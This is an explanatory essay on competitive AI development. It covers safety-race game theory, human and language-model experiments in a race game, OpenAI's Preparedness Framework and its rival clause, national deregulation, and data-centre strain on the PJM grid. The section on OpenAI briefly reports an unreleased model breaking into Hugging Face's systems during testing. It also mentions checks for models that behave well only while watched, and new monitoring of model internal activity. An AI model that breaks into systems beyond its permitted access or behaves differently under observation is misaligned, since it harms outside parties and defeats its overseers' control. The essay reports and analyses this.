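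Tan considers two remedies. The first is a deposit that a developer forfeits for deploying an unsafe system. To make developers wait as long as the planner would, the deposit in the example would have to be 400, twice what one player loses in the event of ruin. Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit large enough to match the end of the world, but smaller deposits would still raise the threshold. The second remedy is to share the prize. If the loser were guaranteed about 48 percent of it, winning would matter so little that players would again wait until the prize reached 420.

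### Do more rivals make the race more dangerous?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean more danger. When every team's capability is public, enmity is 1 and capabilities range up to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone. The effect can reverse when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, since a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

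Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that having two rivals was the worst case. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 budget model, in which more firms make matters worse, so the difference must come from the assumptions.

In his 2025 model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown limit it destroys everyone. All players release a version, so the most reckless one sets the risk for all. If they survive, they compete for a prize, and a stronger technology gives a better chance of winning. A player that is more cautious than the most reckless one is no safer and is less likely to win, so all the players end up equally reckless.

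The table shows the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, calculated with Polborn's formula for a case where the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. The calculation assumes that every player regards a catastrophe as ten times as bad as winning is good.

| Number of players | A stronger technology helps somewhat (α = 3) | A stronger technology is nearly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
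| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A slight edge noticeably improves a player's odds of winning against one opponent, but it helps less against nine, because any of the nine might still win. The harm a player suffers by triggering the catastrophe hardly changes with the number of players, since dying is just as bad in a large group as in a small one. In Hardin's pasture, by contrast, each herdsman bears a smaller share of the damage as more herdsmen join.

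The budget model differs from Polborn's mainly in how much danger recklessness adds. When Polborn's players are all equally reckless, one that becomes more reckless creates new danger and bears all of it. In the budget model, only one firm reaches AGI first, so a firm that speeds up partly replaces a rival's risky AGI with its own. The more rivals it has, the less difference its restraint makes. The budget model also spreads a fixed pool of resources over more firms, whereas a player that shows restraint in Polborn's model gives up only competitive strength.

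Polborn's result also holds fixed how much the most eager player wants to win, but in practice a new entrant may be more eager than anyone already in the race. If the two players who face a 6.7 percent risk are joined by a third for whom a catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good, the risk rises to 22 percent by Polborn's formula, because the most eager player alone determines how reckless everyone becomes. Even the safest equilibrium isn't guaranteed, since total recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because no player gains by being the only careful one.

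AI development has features of both models. Several companies sell comparable systems, and one dangerous system might be enough for a catastrophe, which fits Polborn's model. Their budgets and talent are limited, and many of them talk about AGI as something that one company will reach first, which fits the budget model. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless we also know how close they are and how careless the least careful one is. In both models, one developer alone would be more careful than two rivals.

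### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Writers on AI often call the race a prisoner's dilemma, and others object. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, for instance, invites readers to enter their own estimates of the probability of doom. The numbers do matter, as Tan's example shows. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, list five factors that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety:

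1. **High trust:** each company expects the others to cooperate.
2. **Shared upside:** all gain a lot if everyone develops AI responsibly.
3. **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it is careful and the others aren't.
4. **Low advantage:** a company gains little by being careless while the others are careful.
5. **Shared downside:** all lose a lot if everyone is careless.

The last four correspond to the four payoffs in a two-player game. In the prisoner's dilemma shown earlier, these were 3, 0, 4 and 1, in the same order, and a company did better by defecting even if it trusted the other to cooperate. If the payoff for defecting alone falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because regulators fine careless companies or customers avoid them, the game becomes a stag hunt. A company should then cooperate if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

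Once the advantage of being careless alone is small, the other factors reduce how much trust the companies need. Any one of these changes lowers the requirement from two-thirds to one half: raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 3.5, raising the payoff for cooperating alone to 0.5, or lowering the payoff for mutual defection to 0.5. A shared catastrophe can therefore help cooperation as well as threaten everyone, because it makes mutual carelessness less attractive.

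Askell and colleagues point out that companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. They think these pressures are weaker in AI, partly because customers can't judge how safe a complex model is. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, just as faulty brakes endanger pedestrians. But they also question how much being first matters. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, which in many markets is worth more than being first. The race may also have no finishing line, in which case companies compete to stay ahead and a single loss isn't final.

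Carelessness isn't always the worse outcome for the group, either. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, use evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. Safe developers pay a cost and move at a speed of 1. Unsafe ones pay nothing and move faster, but risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains. If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast and the prize is large and near, the outcomes fall into three ranges:

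| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | What developers come to do | What is best for them as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Intervention is needed only in the middle range of risk. The model's payoffs there form a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67 percent and a stag hunt from there to 78 percent. In the stag hunt, developers still drift into carelessness because they can't rely on others to be careful.

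Punishing all unsafe development would help in the middle range but also suppress useful risk-taking in the lowest, and regulators may not know which range they are in. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise safety. Those who break the promise are slowed down by their partner or an outside institution, while those who never promised face no penalty. In the simulations, this produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone, without suppressing useful risk-taking.

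The case for tolerating carelessness depends on this model's assumption that a disaster destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also harmed competitors and the public, as in the other models, carelessness would be worth tolerating only at much lower levels of risk.

### Does safety always cost speed?

In all of these models, a developer must give something up to become safer. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability one for one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take both from the same budget, Han and colleagues make safe developers slower, and Polborn makes restricted technology weaker. In Tan's model, a developer can become safer only by waiting. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which adapts Armstrong and colleagues' model to companies, assumes that meeting higher safety standards slows a developer down.

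Some precautions put a developer at a disadvantage. A rival can release first while the developer spends months testing, and computing power used for safety experiments can't be used to train the next model. Other safety work helps sales. Customers want a system that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so a company would pay for that kind of reliability even if it cared only about profit. Where safety and performance improve together, developers gain nothing by neglecting safety, so there is no race to the bottom.

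Free-riding should therefore be worst for precautions that customers don't notice and that mainly protect other people, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether it behaves well only while it is being watched. A developer that skips these precautions saves time immediately. So a company could spend more on safety every year and still neglect the work that matters most for preventing a catastrophe.

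The models also assume that each developer knows how much risk a given cut in safety adds and that, apart from Tan's saviours, they all agree about it. Real developers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. One that thinks the risk is negligible will skip precautions even with no rivals. Sharing the prize or promising to slow down together would not change its mind; it would need evidence that the danger is real.

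## Do people, models and companies take more risks when rivals are close?

The race models predict that a developer will cut safety when a rival is close, but there is little evidence on how anyone behaves in such a race, and it is recent. Most of it comes from two experiments published in 2026, one with people and one with language models. The evidence on companies and governments is mainly what they have written, announced and argued.

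### A race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. They then saw each other's choice and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which made nine rounds on average.

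The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned points in each round. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe was faster, and it also paid more in every round, whatever the other player chose.

The cost came at the end. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time ran the maximum risk of a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen it half the time ran half that risk, and losers ran none. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The rules imply these average earnings for players who never change their choice:

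| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60 and 90 percent, they do much worse. But a little recklessness is tempting at every level. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice turns a tie into a win. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that choice carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything and raises average earnings from 59 to 99.

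Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. But after the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how often they did so.

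They then added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that accounted for the players' backgrounds. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the added group and 23 percent of the group facing a 60 percent risk.

The findings that gave the paper its title came from a later search through the data. Players tended to copy their opponents. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had just done so. The effect was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless throughout.

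The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the regression also included each player's first choice of the race. However, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggested that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that all these results are associations, because anything that happened earlier in a race can influence the next choice.

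In this game, a setback hurt the player who had taken the risk but didn't affect the rival's earnings, so the experiment tests rivalry but not whether people take more risks when others share the harm. It also can't isolate the effect of rivalry, because everyone had a rival. Running the race with a solo player would show how much risk people take without competition, and a version in which one setback ruined both players would be closer to the danger that the formal models describe.

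### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five of them small and inexpensive. Each model played against copies of itself.

The table shows how often the five small models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. It also shows the results for people, excluding their first round, and the prediction of a theoretical model in which players gradually adopt whichever strategies earn most.

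| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The incentives were the same for everyone, but behaviour ranged from almost always careful to almost always reckless. Neither people nor any of these models showed anything close to the sharp switch that the theory predicts between 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit their theory to the human results only by assuming that players respond weakly to earnings and often try strategies at random.

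Claude Opus 5, one of the two larger models, almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. That is a sensible policy for a player that expects its opponent to do the same, since two players who both choose Unsafe come out ahead only when the risk is 10 percent.

Two players can also have similar averages but play differently. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, 54 percent of the time compared with 56 percent. But when Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move, the opponent's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was the closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent, though it chose Unsafe much less often than they did. People also varied far more among themselves. The researchers sorted the races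 into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players, while nearly all of the two Claude models' races fit two patterns.

Pham and colleagues extended the game to three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4 nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these results can't show whether more rivals make a race more dangerous.

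The larger races show why it is hard to measure the effect of falling behind. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it led. When the instructions described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. The researchers suspect that recklessness had put those companies in the lead, since Unsafe moves are faster. The same problem affects the human data. Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, but this doesn't mean that winning made them reckless.

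The description of the executive affected the models' choices more than anything in the race itself. Moving from the most cautious of six descriptions to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Only Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven, took a full comprehension test. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

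### A safety rule that depends on rivals

No experiment of this kind exists for AI companies, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how a rival's behaviour could change the company's own precautions. OpenAI requires special safeguards before it releases a model at the "High" level, which means the model would significantly increase an existing danger, such as large-scale cyberattacks. If a model would create a new kind of danger, it reaches the "Critical" level, and OpenAI requires safeguards while the model is still being developed.

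The version of April 2025 has a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it attaches three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
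- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The framework includes the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". In ordinary release decisions, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose.

The reasoning resembles Tan's model, in which a developer ignores a catastrophe that its rival would cause anyway. If criminals can already use a rival's model to attack hospitals, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. But every company can make that argument. If all of them adopted the clause, each could be only slightly more careful than the least careful one and still truthfully report that it had added little to the total risk. The three conditions would slow this decline in care, and the requirement to announce any change would make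 it visible.

The clause shows that OpenAI planned for competitive pressure but doesn't show that it has given in to it. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted in 2025 that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Competition could explain the shorter reviews, but so could better automated tests. OpenAI says it relies more on such tests partly because its releases have become more frequent.

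In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It said there that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it announced that it was rewriting the framework.

### When OpenAI slowed down

The rewrite followed two events that also led OpenAI to slow its own work. During testing, an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and was pausing some work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

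By 18 August OpenAI had gone further, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It had paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold, and made a new form of monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models. The monitoring checks a model's internal activity as it produces each word or fragment of a word, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20 percent to the computing required. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and described stronger safeguards for its release.

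In most of the formal models, a company that gives up this much time and computing power falls behind its rivals. OpenAI gave them up anyway, which is some evidence against the view that competition leaves developers no choice. But the delay was only two weeks, and OpenAI itself faced much of the danger. A model that breaks into other companies' computers can bring its developer lawsuits and drive away customers, and the framework lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the systems that a Critical model might attack. Even a purely selfish company would guard against these risks. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether companies will take precautions that mainly protect outsiders, the kind that free-riding should affect most.

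The breach itself may also have had little to do with racing. The model that escaped was not under the new monitoring because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. A developer without rivals could have made the same mistake. Competition may still have contributed, for instance by leaving less time to study the model, but the public account doesn't establish that.

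### Can developers race to the top?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that competition can make developers safer. In the strategy he calls a "race to the top", one company shows that a responsible practice is feasible, then uses market pressure to get others to adopt it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his case at length and disputes it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

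Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the press. He also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

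This comes from an interested party, but there is some independent evidence that good practices spread. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta helped shape its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. The same framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own standards in response to a careless rival. A reporting format is easy to copy, though. A harder test is whether companies copy practices that delay them by months or use a large share of their computing power.

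Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that the recruitment effect is real and usually helpful. He worries that applicants may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead the companies they turn down. His main objection is that Anthropic, by building ever more capable systems, pushes its rivals to hurry as well as to be responsible. That might be a good trade if Anthropic's own safety standards were high enough, but Mowshowitz considers them badly inadequate. He adds that a company in second place could still set an example.

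In the budget model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an extra firm speeds up the race, while a firm that credibly commits to safety slows it down. A careful company therefore improves the race by joining only if its commitment to safety slows the race more than its entry speeds it up, and nobody has measured either effect.

The recruitment effect should also work best for practices that outsiders can see. Engineers can judge more than customers can, so competition for staff may reward some precautions that buyers never notice. But it can't discourage bad practices that a company keeps secret. Amodei doesn't rely on recruitment alone, and also wants laws that would bind every developer.

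### Do governments relax rules to keep up?

Countries could face the same temptation as companies. A government that relaxes its AI rules may gain an industry or a military advantage, while people elsewhere bear part of the added danger. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Abiri argues that this is already happening, and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

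Most of his evidence is American. President Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to the country's technological leadership. Vice President Vance warned an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law. OpenAI and Google made similar arguments about global competition when advising the government on its AI plans.

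Abiri replies that the sacrifice doesn't bring the promised benefits. He argues that a lead in AI is brief because the technology spreads quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also contends that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that weak oversight makes cyberattacks and biological weapons more likely.

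The shrinking gap gives both countries a good reason to agree on common rules, since neither can expect to stay ahead for long. But it may also tempt them more to break those rules, since teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut safety most when they are nearly equal. Amodei reaches Abiri's conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei holds that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

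The speeches and votes are on record, but Abiri infers that rivalry caused them. Rules have also become stricter in some places during the same race. OpenAI wrote its May 2026 compliance document because California passed a law on frontier AI and the European Union adopted a code of practice for general-purpose models. Competition might have weakened those rules, so they don't refute the theory, but they show that rivalry doesn't always prevent stricter regulation.

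Abiri's explanation for why the belief persists also fits poorly with a pure race to the bottom. He thinks it serves powerful interests, namely technology companies that prefer to avoid accountability and politicians who prefer simple stories. To the extent that he is right, the race is partly an excuse, and companies would still lobby against regulation if the United States and China agreed to stop competing.

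## Is competition for chips and electricity a commons problem?

Rival developers also compete for inputs, chiefly chips, memory and electricity. Memory is scarce in 2026, and the operator of the largest American power grid expects a shortage of generating capacity. Scarcity creates a commons problem only when the input is a common-pool resource, meaning that using it leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people out. Every input below meets the first condition, but only the last also meets the second.

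| Input | Can the supplier keep people out? | Does use leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, by not shipping them | Yes | Private |
| Memory chips | Yes, by not shipping them | Yes | Private |
| Electrical energy | Yes, with a meter and a switch | Yes | Private |
| Spare capacity on a grid | Mostly not | Yes, when demand grows | Common-pool |

### Dearer memory and overgrazed pasture

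AI data centres need a great deal of memory, and makers of phones and computers have to bid against them for it. Android Authority (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, cites the market researcher IDC as saying that existing supply agreements and orders for AI take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs each to fall about 14 percent.

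Suppose a factory makes ten memory modules, and ten phone makers want one each. The first values a module at 11, the next at 12, and so on up to 20. The price is 10, so all of them buy. Then a data centre arrives that wants four modules and values each at 30. The price rises to just over 14, and the four phone makers with the lowest values drop out. The other six pay about 4 more each, and the factory receives the extra 24 or so. The four modules have moved from phone makers who valued them at 50 in total to a data centre that values them at 120.

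By contrast, when one of the ten users in the earlier example took an extra unit, nobody received the 18 that the other nine lost. Both cases involve an externality. Economists call the kind that works only through prices pecuniary, and it mostly moves wealth from buyers to sellers, whereas overgrazing destroys wealth.

Higher memory prices give factories a reason to make more memory, whereas higher fish prices encourage every boat to catch more, which leaves fewer fish to breed.

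The memory shortage still does harm. How much buyers will pay depends partly on how rich they are, and IDC expects companies to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Prices also allocate memory badly if a few manufacturers hold back supply to keep prices high, or if a buyer stockpiles memory to keep it from rivals. But these are problems of poverty and market power, and they need different remedies from a commons problem.

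### What a capacity auction buys

Electricity combines a private good, energy, with a shared one, spare capacity. Energy is private because a meter records what each customer uses and the supplier can disconnect anyone who doesn't pay. But a grid also needs spare power plants for the coldest mornings and hottest afternoons, when demand peaks and some plants break down. The spare plants may run for only a few hours a year, so selling energy may not cover their costs.

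In a capacity auction, the grid operator pays power plants to be available, whether or not they run. PJM, which operates the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., forecasts the highest demand in a future year and adds a reserve. Plant owners name the price they would accept to promise capacity. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and pays all of them the same price. The companies that sell electricity to customers share the bill.

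The reserve is hard to divide among customers. When supply falls short, operators must cut demand within minutes or risk a much wider collapse, usually by switching off whole districts in turn. A household that has paid for spare capacity is on the same line as a neighbour that hasn't, so both lose power, and each would prefer the other to pay. PJM therefore buys the reserve on everyone's behalf, aiming for enough that it expects to run short on only one day in ten years.

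On an ordinary day, this reserve is like street lighting, because protecting one home doesn't reduce the protection for another. But a new data centre that draws power at the peak uses up some of the margin that protects everyone else. If PJM can buy enough extra capacity and the data centre pays its share, the margin stays the same, but a commons problem begins when demand grows faster than anyone can build power plants.

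### A shortfall on the largest American grid

That has now happened at PJM. In its July 2026 auction for the year starting in June 2028, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts (MW), and utilities that arrange their own supply added 10,864 MW. According to PJM (2026), the total was 6,831 MW below what the one-day-in-ten-years standard requires. The previous auction also fell about 6,500 MW short. Those were the first two auctions in which PJM's grid as a whole missed the standard.

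The table combines prices and reserves from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) with demand figures from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Monitoring Analytics is the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. The reserve is the percentage by which capacity exceeds forecast peak demand.

| Year beginning in June | Price per MW per day | Reserve | Target reserve | Data centre demand in the forecast |
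|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% | 7,927 MW |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 18.9% | 18.6% | 11,993 MW |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 14.9% | 20.0% | 17,071 MW |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 14.7% | 20.0% | 21,470 MW |

Forecast demand from data centres grew by about 13,500 MW over these four auctions, roughly twice the final shortfall. PJM also raised its reserve target, but the latest reserve would have missed the old target too.

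PJM describes a shortfall as slimmer reserves and greater risk, which doesn't mean that the lights will go out. If data centres keep multiplying, PJM could expect to run short on more than 13 days a year in the worst case of a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, over 100 times as often as the standard allows (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*).

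The last three prices in the table were all at a price cap. The price had jumped from $28.92 in the year before the table begins to $269.92 the next year, which caused a political outcry. PJM then worked with state governors and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves its rules, to set a cap and a floor for four auctions. Without the cap, the July price would have been about $555, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*, and the charges about $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion.

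A price cap saves customers money but weakens the incentive to build power plants, which may make the grid less reliable. But the cap accounted for little of the shortfall in July. Owners had offered only 1,277 MW more than PJM bought, so PJM would still have been more than 5,500 MW short if it had accepted every offer, whatever the price.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. PJM usually buys capacity more than three years ahead, but it held this auction only 23 months ahead, which left too little time to build most new plants. New and upgraded plants supplied just 525 MW. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors hesitate because they don't know how many data centres will be built or what PJM's future rules will be. A trade group for power producers is more optimistic, pointing to 811 projects, totalling about 220,000 MW, in PJM's latest round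 of applications to connect.

### Are data centres to blame for the bill?

Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion to existing and forecast data centres. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46 percent of all charges.

Most of this is probably a price effect. At $325 per MW per day, a year's capacity for 21,470 MW costs about $2.5 billion. The rest of the $6.3 billion would then be extra money that other customers pay power plant owners for capacity they needed anyway. Households have reason to resent this, but it is more like a rise in memory prices than the overgrazing of a shared pasture. The 6,831 MW shortfall is closer to overgrazing, because customers lose some of their protection against power cuts and nobody gains what they lose.

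SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells energy data and forecasts to the industry, blames PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), the firm rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimates that PJM undercounts the capacity of its existing plants by about 3,800 MW. The firm argues that PJM overlooks the extra power turbines produce in cold air and the work owners have done since Storm Elliott, a severe winter storm in 2022, to protect plants from freezing.

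They estimate that the error cost customers about $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The sum is so large because every plant receives the same price, which climbs steeply when supply is tight. For the year beginning in June 2025, they calculate that better modelling would have saved $6.7 billion, even though PJM would have bought only 14 MW less.

The firm has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells access to a live version of its rebuilt model. But PJM's own numbers give the claim some support. In the July auction, PJM credited existing gas plants with about 2,800 MW more than before, partly because plants had performed better in recent cold spells. Even if all of the 3,800 MW exists, PJM would still be about 3,000 MW short.

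The two accounts of the cost can also both be true. Prices were so sensitive that either fewer data centres or a more generous count of power plants could have saved billions. Adding the $12 billion to the data centres' share would count some of the same money twice.

Other critics accept PJM's arithmetic but dislike its auction design. In *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, Greene and Willey (2026) argue that PJM came to depend too much on short-term prices. Boswall and colleagues object that the auction offers one-year contracts and pays old plants the same premium as new ones. A high price can therefore enrich the owners of existing plants for years before it adds much to the reserve.

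### Who should pay for the missing reserve?

Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, wants to take data centres out of the general auction. He told Utility Dive, a trade news site, that data centres should contract for their own power plants, and that PJM should hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. That way, other customers wouldn't have to pay for plants meant for data centres that never open. In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring thinks the companies can't keep that promise in PJM under its current rules.

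PJM's board has instead proposed a "backstop" auction, a single purchase of new capacity to fill the gap. The auction would offer contracts of up to 15 years and pay an average of at most $555 per MW per day, according to the American Public Power Association. An analyst at the bank BNP Paribas doubted this would be enough to get more large gas plants built. PJM would buy less if other buyers signed contracts for new plants or if data centres committed to cutting their demand when needed.

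The plan relies on state governments to keep the cost off household bills (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). On 29 September, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months and opened a hearing on questions including who should pay (Troutman Energy Report, 2026, *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal*). PJM had intended to start taking offers the next day but postponed the auction.

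A companion proposal, Connect and Manage, might do more to solve the commons problem. A new data centre that didn't bring its own power plant could still connect to the grid, but it would have to accept cuts when power was short. Operators can't easily cut off one house without its neighbours, but a large data centre usually has its own connection, so PJM could exclude it from the reserve. The data centre would then no longer use up other people's protection, provided it switched off when told to.

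The latest dispute concerns PJM's next regular auction, due on 9 December 2026. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to delay the auction until it removed data centres from its forecast. PJM's board refused. Advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio then asked FERC to postpone the auction and order a separate one for data centres. They argue that households could otherwise pay billions for data centres that nobody builds.

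PJM answered that FERC couldn't reasonably settle such a sweeping change in an emergency proceeding begun less than two weeks before the auction. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) also reports that the board's chair, Paula Conboy, said that the price cap already protects customers and that leaving out data centres could mean buying less capacity and weakening the grid.

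Both sides have a point, because customers pay for plants they don't need if the forecast is too high, and the reserve shrinks if it is too low. But a separate auction protects the reserve only if data centres must either buy enough capacity in it or go without power in a shortage. If PJM dropped them from the forecast and imposed neither condition, its calculated reserve would look adequate, but data centres would still be using it.

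### Buying more to stay ahead

Developers would have another problem even if chips and electricity were plentiful, because part of the value of computing power comes from having more of it than rivals, and no market can give every developer more than the others.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the computing power they buy. Factories sell chips at cost and never run out. If both developers spend 5, each wins half the time and makes 45 on average. If one spends 25 and the other 5, the bigger spender wins five times out of six. Their average gains, after subtracting what they spend, are:

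| Prize of 100 | Other spends 5 | Other spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Spend 5** | 45, 45 | 12, 58 |
| **Spend 25** | 58, 12 | 25, 25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both developers spend 25 and each gains 25 instead of 45. Spending 25 each is still the Nash equilibrium if they can choose any amount. With ten developers, each would spend 9, for a total of 90, and expect to gain only 1.

Each developer buys chips to take some of its rivals' chance of winning, and when they all do it, their efforts cancel out, even though nobody has used up a shared resource. Cheaper chips wouldn't help. If the price halved, each of the two developers would buy twice as many, spend the same 25 and still win half the time.

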